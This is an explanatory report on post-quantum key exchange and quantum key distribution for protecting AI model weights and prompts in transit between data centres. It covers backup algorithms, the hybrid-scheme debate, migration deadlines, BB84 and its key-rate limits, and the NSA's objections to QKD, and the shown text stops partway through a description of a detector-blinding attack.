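The precaution that adds the least overhead is to use a larger version of the same method. CIRG advises organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes per connection. The larger version makes every known attack harder, including Anthropic's, but it may not help if someone finds a fundamentally better way to exploit the structure.

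A stronger precaution is to add a second method that rests on different mathematics. There are three main candidates for key exchange:

**HQC** relies on error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. The sender encodes a message, then deliberately adds errors that only someone with the private key can remove efficiently. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and planned to finish the standard in 2027. HQC also uses a regular structure to save space, which a future attack might exploit.

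**Classic McEliece** also relies on codes and is based on a design Robert McEliece published in 1978. Nearly five decades of attacks have barely reduced its security, the best record of any post-quantum key exchange, but its public keys are very large.

**FrodoKEM** uses learning with errors on unstructured lattices, as in the small example with x and y, but with hundreds of unknowns. It is immune to attacks that depend on ML-KEM's polynomial structure, though a better general attack on lattice problems could break both.

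The table compares versions designed for roughly the same security level. The last column uses the earlier example of a service with a billion 10-kilobyte exchanges a day (10 terabytes in total), each on its own connection.

| Method | A sends | B sends | Key material per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 2.3 TB |
| HQC | about 4,500 bytes | about 9,000 bytes | 13.5 TB |
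| FrodoKEM | about 15,600 bytes | about 15,800 bytes | 31 TB |
| Classic McEliece | 524,160 bytes | 156 bytes | 524 TB |

For the one-terabyte set of weights, even Classic McEliece costs almost nothing. Its half a megabyte is about half a millionth of the file and takes 10 microseconds on the 400-gigabit link. The difficulty is that TLS 1.3 limits a public key to 65,535 bytes. The developer could get around this by encrypting the file before sending it:

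1. Data centre B generates a fresh McEliece key pair and sends A the public key, signed so that A knows it is genuine.
2. A uses the public key to create a shared secret, derives an AES key from it and encrypts the file.
3. A sends the encrypted file to B over an ordinary hybrid TLS connection.
4. B decrypts the file, and both sides delete the keys.

An eavesdropper would then have to break the TLS connection and Classic McEliece to read the weights.

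Prompts need longer protection, but a separate HQC exchange for every prompt would more than double the service's traffic. If each connection carried 20 prompts, the extra data would fall to about 675 bytes per prompt. A second method is easiest to add on links between data centres, where many users' prompts can share one key exchange.

For signatures, the lattice-based ML-DSA already has a standardised backup in SLH-DSA, which is based on hashes. A developer that signs its model files with both would not have to rely on lattices to detect altered weights.

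### The dispute over hybrids

Most browsers combine ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve method X25519. Government agencies disagree about whether this is a good idea.

The NSA sees no security need for hybrids in US national security systems. It trusts the largest version of ML-KEM on its own and permits hybrids mainly where a protocol or a connection to other equipment requires them. It objects that using two methods complicates the software, which makes mistakes more likely, and that operators will have to migrate again to remove the older method. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view and treats hybrids as an interim measure.

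The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, recommend hybrids because cryptographers have studied the new methods for much less time than the old ones. BSI also recommends FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece as more conservative choices. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein formally objected in 2025 when the group that maintains TLS adopted a draft for using ML-KEM without a second method.

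The failure of a method called SIKE supports the case for hybrids. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on real internet traffic in 2019, but always combined with X25519, so the break didn't expose that traffic to anyone with an ordinary computer.

A hybrid also protects against programming errors. In 2023 researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, leaked information about the private key through the timing of certain divisions. An attacker who recovered the key this way would still have to break X25519.

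The elliptic-curve half of a hybrid does not protect against quantum computers, and the weakness found by Anthropic and OpenAI may make it less useful against ordinary ones. An improved version of the lattice attack, which needs a quantum computer, would leave a connection using X25519 and ML-KEM with no second line of defence. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematical foundations. ML-KEM and a code-based method would be a better pair for data that must stay secret for decades.

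X25519 is still worth keeping alongside ML-KEM for now. It adds only 64 bytes, browsers and servers already support the combination, and it protects traffic if ML-KEM is broken as SIKE was. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, NIST's latest transition report confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can be certified in the US.

### The deadlines

The NSA's advisory of 2 December tells operators, owners and suppliers of national security systems to list every public-key method they use, modernise the systems that issue and check certificates, decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update, and move TLS services to version 1.3 with approved settings (reported in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

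In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but they still asked industry to upgrade quickly. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) names eight companies that support the guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

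The first deadline is 1 January 2027, less than a month away. From then, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's current list of approved cryptography. An executive order issued earlier in 2026 brought forward the deadline for civilian agencies to complete the transition, from 2035 to 2030.

In October 2026, NIST published its roadmap for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It is mainly for federal agencies, which have orders to move their most sensitive systems first. According to Ivezic, the roadmap deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. NIST uses "deprecated" to mean that an organisation may still use a method but must accept the risk.

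Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish adopting the post-quantum standards several years from now, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027 and said that critical systems would be done earlier (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

| Date | What is due | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Quantum-resistant methods in new purchases for US national security systems | Otto |
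| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Johnson |
| 2029 | Google's migration | Otto |
| 2030 | End of the transition for US federal agencies | Otto |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated in the US | Ivezic |

Websites may have to move sooner. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter that summarises press reports, lists three new dates. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February 2027. Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. If the Chrome date is right, Google regards forged certificates as a near-term risk. That would fit the suspicion that the undisclosed weakness affects P-256.

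The federal deadline of 2030 leaves little time if a quantum computer can break elliptic curves in 2031. If the undisclosed weakness leads to a practical attack within a year, that deadline would be years too late, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's date would be just early enough to protect new traffic. Traffic sent before the change may still be exposed, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to the NSA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

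Some experts warn against panic. Soghoian calls panic an expensive way to carry out major upgrades and blames it on a lack of solid information. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, wants organisations with sensitive data to speed up but advises a measured approach for most users. Ryan tells organisations that already use ML-KEM to leave it unchanged, because a mistake in a rushed key replacement is more likely to expose data than Anthropic's algorithm is.

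An AI developer can sensibly adopt the post-quantum standards first for key exchange on links outside its buildings and for signing keys built into hardware. Ordinary server certificates can follow, unless the December weakness makes forgery practical soon.

### What a migration involves

In principle, the change can be as small as a new line in a server's settings. For the transfer of weights from A to B, the developer would update the TLS software at both ends, list the hybrid method first and check the logs to confirm that the machines use it.

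The same file passes through many other systems, though. An IPsec gateway or MACsec device on the route may have its own key exchange. A key-management service may wrap the storage keys with RSA. Servers prove their identity with elliptic-curve certificates, and network cards and GPUs check signatures on their firmware. If the developer upgrades only the TLS connection, an attacker who forges a firmware update can still get into the machine that holds the weights.

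A typical migration has five stages:

1. **Inventory.** Staff and scanning tools find every use of public-key cryptography, including those inside purchased products.
2. **Ranking.** The organisation sorts these uses by how long the data must stay secret and how hard each system is to change.
3. **Key exchange.** Engineers update software and gateways and switch on post-quantum methods next to the old ones.
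4. **Signatures.** They replace certificates, software-signing keys and, where possible, the keys that devices use to check updates.
5. **Removal.** Once logs show that nothing depends on the old methods, engineers switch them off so that an attacker can't force a connection to use them.

Removing the old algorithm is often the slowest part of moving to a new one. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, then a common hash function, was weaker than its designers intended, but the main browsers did not stop accepting certificates that relied on it until 2017.

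Many delays arise because suppliers have to act in sequence. Moody and colleagues list protocol standards, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, certificate systems and finally applications. Library programmers usually wait for the protocol standard, and a hardware maker may then need a government certificate, which can take more than a year. The customer at the end can do little to speed this up.

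Compatibility is another problem. When Chrome turned on hybrid key exchange for its desktop users in 2024, some servers and network devices dropped connections because they couldn't handle an opening message split across two packets. This equipment had worked for years with shorter messages, so its owners had no reason to suspect a fault.

Partners are another source of delay. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitment covers their own systems. If data centre B belongs to a cloud provider that hasn't migrated, the transfer falls back to an older key exchange or fails.

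The NSA warns, in the advisory that DiMolfetta reported on, that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Chips often store, in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, the key that checks their first piece of software. An AI accelerator installed in 2027 with such an elliptic-curve key could still be running in 2032. No software update would stop it from accepting a forged signature, so the developer has to ask about the key before buying the chip.

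Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly without rebuilding the system. TLS provides some of it, because the two machines negotiate which method to use. Elsewhere, engineers have to design for it, for example by keeping cryptographic choices in a central setting instead of scattering them through the code, leaving room for larger keys and signatures, and practising a replacement before they need one. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the company Keyfactor, told Otto that crypto-agility also requires knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and having a plan to replace it without disrupting the business. Keyfactor sells tools for that work, but CIRG, which has nothing to sell, gives similar advice.

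Agility adds work and risk, since each additional method is more code to test and another option that an attacker may try to force. A developer can limit both by allowing only two or three combinations on its internal links. One could be the current hybrid, and another could use HQC or FrodoKEM and stay switched off until needed. If someone improves the lattice attack, the developer can change the key exchange between A and B in days.

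## How does quantum key distribution work, and what does it guarantee?

The key exchanges described so far are secure only while nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem. Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on the physics of light instead. Data centre A sends data centre B a stream of extremely faint light pulses that carry random bits, and the two sites turn B's measurements into a secret key. Anyone who measures the pulses on the way disturbs them, and A and B can detect the disturbance. A then encrypts the weights with the key and sends them separately over an ordinary link.

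*Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 1984) described the first QKD protocol, BB84, named after their initials and the year. A version of it is still the standard method. Bennett and Brassard received the 2025 Turing Award (Banks, 2026, *Quantum physicists Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard win $1m Turing Award*).

### How a photon carries a bit

A photon is the smallest unit of light. Its polarisation is the direction in which its electric field oscillates, and A uses this direction to encode one bit in either of two ways, called bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontally polarised photon stands for 0 and a vertically polarised one for 1. In the diagonal basis, a photon polarised at 45 degrees stands for 0 and one at 135 degrees for 1.

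B has to measure in the right basis to read the bit. A photon passes a polarising filter with probability cos²(d), where d is the angle between the photon's polarisation and the filter. A vertical photon always passes a vertical filter (cos² 0° = 1) and never a horizontal one (cos² 90° = 0), so a rectilinear measurement reads it correctly. A diagonal photon passes either filter with probability cos² 45° = 1/2, so the same measurement gives a random bit. The photon leaves the filter with the filter's polarisation and no trace of its original one, so measuring it again doesn't help. No one can copy the photon first and try both bases, because quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown states.

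### BB84 with eight photons

1. For each photon, A picks a random bit and a random basis, and sends the matching polarisation.
2. B picks a basis at random for each photon, measures it and notes the result.
3. After the photons have arrived, B announces over an ordinary connection which bases it used, but not its results. A replies which of them were right.
4. Both sides discard the other photons. This step is called sifting.

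| Photon | A's bit | A's basis | Polarisation | B's basis | B's result | Sifted key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rectilinear | 90° | rectilinear | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | diagonal | 45° | rectilinear | 1 (random) | – |
| 3 | 0 | rectilinear | 0° | diagonal | 0 (random) | – |
| 4 | 1 | diagonal | 135° | diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | rectilinear | 0° | rectilinear | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | diagonal | 135° | rectilinear | 0 (random) | – |
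| 7 | 1 | diagonal | 135° | diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | rectilinear | 0° | diagonal | 1 (random) | – |

Both sides now hold 1101. B also got the right bit for photon 3, but only by luck, so they discard that photon too. In a real fibre, most photons never arrive. B reports which ones it detected and both sides discard the rest, so loss slows the exchange without revealing anything.

On average, sifting discards half of the detected photons. Many modern systems reduce this waste by using one basis most of the time and the other mainly to check for eavesdropping.

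### What an eavesdropper disturbs

Suppose an eavesdropper measures every photon and sends B a replacement with the polarisation it found. A sent photon 4 polarised at 135 degrees. If the eavesdropper measures it in the diagonal basis, it reads a 1 and sends B an identical photon. If it measures in the rectilinear basis, it gets a random result, say vertical, and sends a vertical photon. B measures that photon diagonally and gets 0 or 1 with equal probability.

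The eavesdropper picks the wrong basis half the time, and half of those photons then give B the wrong bit. The sifted key therefore contains 1/2 × 1/2 = 25 per cent errors. To check for them, A and B publicly compare a random sample of the sifted bits, then discard it. Each compared bit agrees with probability 0.75, so 20 bits all agree with probability 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent. Comparing 20 bits therefore reveals the eavesdropper about 99.7 per cent of the time.

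An eavesdropper who measures fewer photons is harder to detect. Measuring one photon in ten causes errors in only 2.5 per cent of the bits, so checking a sample of 20 bits would reveal the eavesdropper only about 40 per cent of the time. With a sample of 500 bits, the eavesdropper would escape detection about three times in a million. Bennett and Brassard found that an eavesdropper who gains an average of b bits of information per photon, which can be at most half a bit, causes errors at a rate of at least b/2.

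An eavesdropper could avoid guessing the bases by waiting until A and B announce them, but it would have to keep the photon until then, and B uses only photons that it has received.

### From sifted bits to a secret key

Real equipment causes errors of a few per cent even without an eavesdropper, and A and B can't tell these errors from those caused by eavesdropping. If they gave up at the first error, they would never get a key. Instead, they estimate the error rate Q from the sample, assume that an eavesdropper caused all of it, and shorten the key enough to remove everything the eavesdropper could have learned.

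A and B first correct the errors. In a simple method, A announces whether each group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Where B's group doesn't match, they split it into smaller groups and compare those the same way until they find the wrong bit. Anyone can listen to these announcements, which reveal some information about the key.

The last step, privacy amplification, removes what an eavesdropper may know. Suppose the eavesdropper knows one of two bits, but A and B don't know which. A and B replace the pair with a single bit, 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who knows only one of the original bits knows nothing about the new one. Real systems shorten the whole string at once with a randomly chosen hash function.

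Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, derived how much key remains. One of them is the Peter Shor whose algorithm breaks RSA. Under ideal conditions, each sifted bit yields 1 − 2h(Q) bits of secret key, where

h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q).

The function h measures uncertainty, rising from 0 when there are no errors to 1 at an error rate of 50 per cent, when B's bits are no better than coin tosses. One h(Q) term accounts for the error correction, and the other for what an eavesdropper could have learned while causing the errors.

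At an error rate of 3 per cent, h = 0.152 + 0.043 = 0.194, so the rate is 1 − 0.389 = 0.611. Out of a million sifted bits, A and B use about 194,000 for each purpose and keep about 611,000. At 11 per cent, h = 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500, so they keep no bits. An eavesdropper who measures every photon causes errors in 25 per cent of the sifted bits, so A and B would abandon the attempt and no key would leak.

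### Laser pulses and decoy states

BB84 assumes that A sends one photon at a time, but most systems use a weak laser, which sends a random number of photons in each pulse. With an average of 0.5 photons per pulse, about 61 per cent of pulses are empty, 30 per cent contain one photon and 9 per cent contain two or more. The photons in one pulse all have the same polarisation, so when there are several, an eavesdropper can keep one and let the others go on to B. Once A and B announce the bases, the eavesdropper measures the kept photon in the correct basis and causes no errors.

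Over a long fibre, this attack could expose the whole key. At 100 km, even a perfect detector would register only about 0.5 per cent of the pulses. The eavesdropper could block every single-photon pulse and use a lower-loss fibre to deliver that 0.5 per cent entirely from the 9 per cent of pulses with spare photons, so B would notice nothing unusual.

Decoy states prevent this. A randomly makes some pulses weaker, say with an average of 0.1 photons, and reveals which ones were these decoys only after B has received them. At that strength, only 0.47 per cent of pulses contain two or more photons. The eavesdropper can't tell whether a given two-photon pulse is a decoy, so it has to treat both kinds alike. To deliver the expected 0.5 per cent of normal pulses, it forwards about one in 18 of those with multiple photons. If it forwards the same proportion of multi-photon decoys, B receives only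 0.026 per cent of all decoys instead of the expected 0.1 per cent. A and B can detect this shortfall, and they use the arrival rates to calculate how many of B's bits came from single photons, since only those bits count towards the secret key.

A source that reliably emits single photons would avoid the problem. Single-photon sources are still imperfect, but *Researchers Achieve Record Distance For Quantum Key Distribution With Single Photons* (Photonics Online, 2026) describes a study in which they performed nearly as well as ideal ones.

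### What the proofs guarantee

Security proofs for QKD hold however much computing power the eavesdropper has. Faster computers or new mathematics can't reveal the key later, because an eavesdropper can't keep a copy of the photons to analyse. By contrast, an attacker who records a post-quantum key exchange can recover the key later if someone breaks ML-KEM.

The guarantee is probabilistic. Under the usual definition, set out in *Security proofs for practical QKD* (Tupkary, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the chance that A and B accept a flawed key must be, roughly, no more than a small number ε. A key is flawed if the two copies differ or if an outsider knows anything about it. Manufacturers typically quote values of ε between 10^−15 and 10^−9, according to *Quantum key distribution for data center security* (Jain, Gehring and colleagues, 2023). The risk adds up with each key, so a system that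 produces one key a minute with ε = 10^−9 has a chance of at most about 0.05 per cent of accepting a flawed key within a year.

An accepted key can still be unsafe. An eavesdropper who measures every photon might, with extraordinary luck, cause no errors in the sample, and A and B would then accept a key that the eavesdropper partly knows. The proof gives an upper limit on how often this can happen.

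The proofs also assume that quantum mechanics is correct, which physicists have no reason to doubt, and that A's and B's random numbers are private. An eavesdropper who can predict A's bases can read every photon without causing an error.

The equipment must also match the mathematical model, which is a harder condition to meet. If the decoy pulses had a slightly different colour from the others, for example, an eavesdropper could tell them apart and treat them differently. Researchers have broken real QKD systems through hardware flaws that the proofs did not cover. Device-independent QKD removes most of this assumption by having both sides test pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked more closely than classical physics allows. The journalist Shen Wei (2026) reported in *量子科技经纬丨量子通信从“点对点”走向“网络化”* that a Chinese team extended its range beyond 100 km in early 2026.

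A and B must also authenticate their ordinary connection. Otherwise an attacker could pose as each side to the other, as with Diffie–Hellman. In Bennett and Brassard's solution, A and B start with a short shared secret and use it to compute a tag for each message. Each tag uses up some of the secret, which they replace with part of the new quantum key. A and B can therefore use QKD to lengthen a secret they already share, but not to create their first one.

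If A and B have no shared secret, they can use digital signatures for the first exchange. QKD doesn't provide signatures, so they would need a method such as ML-DSA, whose security rests on mathematical assumptions. As in TLS, though, breaking the signature method later would not expose the key.

The security proofs have had gaps too. In a review, Tupkary and colleagues found that no single publication had proved a complete, realistic version of decoy-state BB84 secure. Many results covered one part of the problem and made assumptions that did not fit the others. *Protocol-level description and self-contained security proof of decoy-state BB84 QKD protocol* (2025) gives a step-by-step proof for a practical laser source. In an update to their review, Tupkary and colleagues mention two newer attempts at a complete proof, which other researchers are still checking.

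### How distance limits the key rate

Standard optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels (dB) of light per kilometre. The fraction of photons that arrive, the transmissivity η, is 10^(−0.2L/10) for a fibre L kilometres long. Over 100 km, 1 per cent of the photons arrive. Ordinary networks amplify the light along the way, but an amplifier can't copy an unknown quantum state.

If only fibre connects A and B, even perfect equipment can produce at most −log₂(1 − η) bits of secret key per pulse, a limit called the repeaterless bound. The last column gives this limit for a transmitter that sends a billion pulses per second.

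| Fibre | Photons that arrive | Maximum key per pulse | Maximum key rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 63% | 1.44 bits | 1.4 Gb/s |
| 50 km | 10% | 0.15 bits | 152 Mb/s |
| 100 km | 1% | 0.0145 bits | 14.5 Mb/s |
| 200 km | 0.01% | 0.00014 bits | 144 kb/s |
| 500 km | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4 × 10^−10 bits | 0.14 b/s |

Real systems stay well below these limits. Horgan, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Key Distribution Hardware Across Operating Conditions*, break down the losses in a laboratory system from 2018. Applied to its billion pulses per second over about 10 km, their figures give:

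| Stage | Effect | Remaining per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.4 photons per pulse on average | 400 million photons |
| Fibre | passes 63% | 252 million |
| Receiver optics | pass 63% | 159 million |
| Detectors | register 31% | 49 million bits |
| Sifting | keeps 90% | 44 million |
| Error correction and privacy amplification | keep 29% | 13 million |

The measured rate was 13.7 million bits per second (Mb/s). The fastest BB84 system in the paper's comparison, from 2023, produced 115.8 Mb/s over 10 km with superconducting detectors. Another reached 3.0 Mb/s over 102 km using fibre with especially low loss.

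Ng, Kanitschar and colleagues (2025), in *Gigabit-rate Quantum Key Distribution on Integrated Photonic Chips*, achieved 1.213 Gb/s over 10 km by measuring the light wave itself instead of counting photons. Their proof covers only attackers who treat every signal separately and in the same way, whereas the proof for the 115.8 Mb/s system covers all attacks. They recorded the signals with an oscilloscope and processed them afterwards. The calculation also requires the measured statistics to match the expected values exactly, which they say is difficult to achieve in long-term use.

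Commercial equipment is slower. Horgan and colleagues tested a Toshiba production unit that delivered 1.4 Mb/s at a loss equivalent to about 45 km of fibre and 0.03 Mb/s at the equivalent of 130 km. An ID Quantique unit delivered about 5 kb/s at most of the losses they tried.

QKD can share a fibre with normal traffic, but bright data signals scatter stray photons into the quantum channel. In one experiment that Horgan and colleagues cite, adding 6 terabits per second of ordinary data to a 50 km fibre cut the key rate from 169 to 106 kb/s. Wang Min (2026), in *中国科大实现抗噪声量子密钥分发*, reports that Chinese researchers ran QKD over 150 km of fibre alongside telecoms equipment from China Unicom. Their method can tolerate about 10,000 times as much noise as before. A developer could therefore add QKD to some links that already carry its weights without leasing a separate fibre.

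### Beyond the repeaterless bound

Twin-field QKD gets past the bound by adding a station, C, halfway between A and B. In its basic form it works like this:

1. A and B each send C a very weak pulse. To encode a 1, they shift the light wave by half a wavelength, and for a 0 they leave it unchanged.
2. C lets the two waves overlap. If they line up, the light goes to one detector, and if they are opposed, it goes to the other.
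3. C announces which detector registered a photon. A and B now know whether their bits match, and B flips its bit if they don't.

C learns only whether the bits were equal, so A and B don't have to trust it. Each detection needs one photon that has travelled half the distance, so the key rate is proportional to √η instead of η. Over 200 km, √η is 1 per cent and η is 0.01 per cent. The difficulty is keeping two lasers in step when they are hundreds of kilometres apart.

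Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *1-Mbps Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution over 200 km*, achieved a key rate of 1.57 Mb/s over 201 km. They used 16 colours of light, tested one after another for about 30 minutes each. In their variant of the protocol, each side's bit depends on whether it sent a pulse. They sent a normal pulse, averaging 0.48 photons, 27 per cent of the time and a decoy pulse, averaging 0.05 photons, 3 per cent of the time. The rest of the time they sent nothing.

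Dong and colleagues report a total key rate of about twice the repeaterless bound, but they appear to compare the total for all 16 colours with the bound for one. Their fibre lost 32.7 dB, and at that loss the bound is 0.00077 bits per pulse, or about 770 kb/s at a billion pulses per second. Each colour produced about 95 kb/s, less than a sixth of the bound, so the high total at this distance comes from running many channels in parallel. If each channel's rate kept falling with √η, it would overtake the bound at roughly 300 km.

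Laboratory experiments with twin-field QKD have reached about 1,000 km. *Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution* (2025), a review of the method, lists a field test over 546 km. Key rates at the longest distances are very low. By the same rule, one of Dong and colleagues' channels would produce about 0.03 bits per second over 1,000 km, before counting detector noise, so a single 256-bit key would take more than two hours.

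Satellites avoid most of the loss in fibre because light fades far more slowly in space than in glass. Only one photon in 10^24 would make it through 1,200 km of fibre. A satellite's beam loses light mainly by spreading out, so doubling the distance leaves about a quarter as much. In 2017 China's Micius satellite sent keys to the ground at about a kilobit per second from up to 1,200 km away. In 2025 a much smaller Chinese satellite, Jinan-1, produced up to 1.07 million key bits in a single pass and linked Beijing with South Africa, 12,900 km away. Both satellites had the keys, so their operators could have read them.

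Micius has also sent pairs of entangled photons to two ground stations 1,120 km apart, which the stations used to create a key that was never stored on the satellite. That experiment, published in 2020, produced only 0.12 bits of key per second. Satellite links also need clear skies, and most work only at night.

Quantum repeaters could one day extend fibre links without revealing the key to the stations in between. They would store quantum states at each station and join short entangled links into a long one. According to Shen Wei, a Chinese team built the first basic module of a scalable repeater in early 2026. Another group sent keys over 540 km of fibre using chip-based equipment.

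### A quantum key for the terabyte

Bennett and Brassard intended the key for a one-time pad, the only kind of encryption that no amount of computing can break. For each bit of the file, A uses a fresh random key bit and flips the file's bit if the key bit is 1. B flips the same bits back. To anyone without the key, every possible file of that length is equally likely. The key has to be as long as the file, and A and B must never reuse it.

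The one-terabyte set of weights would need 8 × 10^12 key bits. At 1 Mb/s, producing them would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| System | Distance | Key rate | Time to produce the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | 10 km | 1,213 Mb/s | 1.8 hours |
| Fastest BB84 system | 10 km | 115.8 Mb/s | 19 hours |
| BB84 with low-loss fibre | 102 km | 3.0 Mb/s | 31 days |
| Dong and colleagues | 201 km | 1.57 Mb/s | 59 days |
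| Toshiba production unit | about 45 km | 1.4 Mb/s | 66 days |
| Toshiba production unit | about 130 km | 0.03 Mb/s | 8.5 years |

The 400-gigabit link can carry the file itself in 20 seconds. A and B could build up the key in advance, but each would then have to store a terabyte of key and guard it as carefully as the weights. The one-time pad also doesn't protect against tampering. Someone who flips a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted weights, so the developer would have to add authentication tags.

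Practical systems therefore use the quantum key for AES encryption. Jain and colleagues calculate that replacing two 256-bit AES keys every second, one for each direction, takes only 512 bits per second. They consider 1 kb/s enough even for links that carry terabits per second. The 20-second transfer would use 10,240 key bits, which the Toshiba unit could produce in about a third of a second at its slowest measured rate. One pass of Jinan-1 could supply about 4,000 AES keys, but a one-time pad for the weights would take 7.5 million passes.

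With AES, however, the secrecy of the weights depends on the cipher as well as on physics. An eavesdropper who records the transfer can't attack the key exchange later, but still has the encrypted weights. Decades of attempts to break AES have failed, but nobody has proved that it is unbreakable. If someone found a practical way to break it, the eavesdropper could read the recorded weights, however securely A and B had agreed on the key.

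## Is quantum key distribution worth using for AI traffic?

For most AI traffic, QKD adds little to the protection a post-quantum software update provides. The best case for using it is on a short, fixed fibre link between two data centres, carrying data that must stay secret for decades. American and European security agencies tell organisations to put post-quantum cryptography first, yet China, South Korea and the EU are building large quantum networks.

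### The case for a quantum link

Advocates of QKD argue that the security of its keys doesn't depend on the difficulty of any mathematical problem. Because nobody can copy the photons, "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks fail against the key exchange.

AI developers also have links that suit quantum key distribution (QKD). Data centres A and B and the fibre route between them are fixed, and one company may control both ends. An analyst quoted in FedTech's *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping* (2026) could imagine interest from "two high-security data centers with a single pipe between them". The users interviewed for *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study commissioned by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), also thought QKD best for a few high-value connections.

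The QKD industry doesn't ask customers to give up post-quantum cryptography. The Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020) calls the choice between QKD and post-quantum cryptography a "false dichotomy". BT, Toshiba, ID Quantique and Thales were among the signatories, several of which sell QKD equipment.

Anthropic's lattice papers slightly strengthen the argument about mathematics. They make it harder to trust any one assumption for the 50 years that some prompts must stay secret. That is a reason to add a second method, but it could be Classic McEliece rather than QKD. QKD also still relies on mathematics, because AES encrypts the data. Otto concluded from the recent discoveries that readiness now depends on being able to switch algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them, and QKD hardware is harder to replace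 than software.

### Authentication and equipment

In October 2020, the NSA published advice on QKD that it had previously kept inside government (NSA, 2020). The advice lists five objections, which also appear in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. The NSA does not recommend QKD for US national security systems unless these objections are overcome. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agency restated this position in October 2026.

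The NSA calls QKD a partial solution because the two parties still need digital signatures or a pre-installed secret to authenticate each other. *Quantum networking technologies*, an August 2025 white paper from the UK's NCSC, points out that post-quantum cryptography can supply both the signatures and a way to agree on keys, so an organisation that adopts it has less reason to buy QKD as well.

That argument does not account for timing. An attacker who records an ML-KEM exchange and breaks ML-KEM ten years later can recover the key, but breaking the signatures that late would not expose a quantum key. The NCSC accepts that pre-installed secrets can work in controlled environments but says they are hard to manage on a large scale. Two data centres need only one such secret, while a hundred sites that all connect to each other need 4,950, one for each pair.

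The NSA also objects to the special equipment. QKD doesn't run in software, is hard to fit into existing networks, and needs a dedicated fibre or a managed beam through the air. Chinese researchers have recently run QKD over 150 km alongside ordinary telecoms traffic, which partly answers the objection about fibre. Suppliers and academics told DSIT that they expect the devices to become smaller and cheaper. Repairs are likely to remain a problem, though, because a faulty detector may need a technician and a new part, whereas a developer can fix a faulty ML-KEM library with an update.

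### Relay stations that can read the key

Beyond a few hundred kilometres of fibre, QKD networks usually depend on trusted nodes, relay stations that hold the key in readable form. Suppose station C sits between A and B:

1. A and C create the key 1011 over one fibre. C and B create the key 0110 over another.
2. C compares the two keys bit by bit, writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and announces the result, 1101.
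3. B flips its own bits wherever C announced a 1. This turns 0110 into 1011, so A and B now share a key.

An eavesdropper who hears 1101 learns nothing about either key by itself. But C knows both keys, so anyone who controls C can decrypt the weights without intercepting any photons. The NSA objects that relays need secure buildings and increase the risk from insiders. Longer routes need more relays, so the risk grows with distance. If each relay had a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, a route with ten of them would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of being unsafe.

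A developer whose data centres are 80 km apart can avoid relays. For longer routes, the two sites can combine the relayed key with an ML-KEM key that they agree on directly, so that a relay station knows only one of the two keys. They can also send parts of the relayed key along separate routes, so that an attacker would have to control a station on each route to get the whole key.

### Attacks on real devices

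The NSA's objection about validation is harder to answer. The agency argues that the security of a QKD system comes from its hardware and engineering rather than from the laws of physics, and that small engineering errors are enough to ruin it. The attacks it cites go back to 2001. In one, the attacker shines a bright pulse into a device and reads its settings from the reflection. In another, which researchers demonstrated in 2008, the attacker shifts the photons' arrival times to exploit small differences between B's detectors.

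The best-known attack followed in 2010. B's detectors are so sensitive that a single photon can set off an avalanche of current. Constant bright light blinds them to single photons, after which they respond only to pulses above a certain strength. An eavesdropper can use this to control what B records:

1. The eavesdropper blinds B's detectors with constant light.
2. It measures each of A's photons in a random basis.
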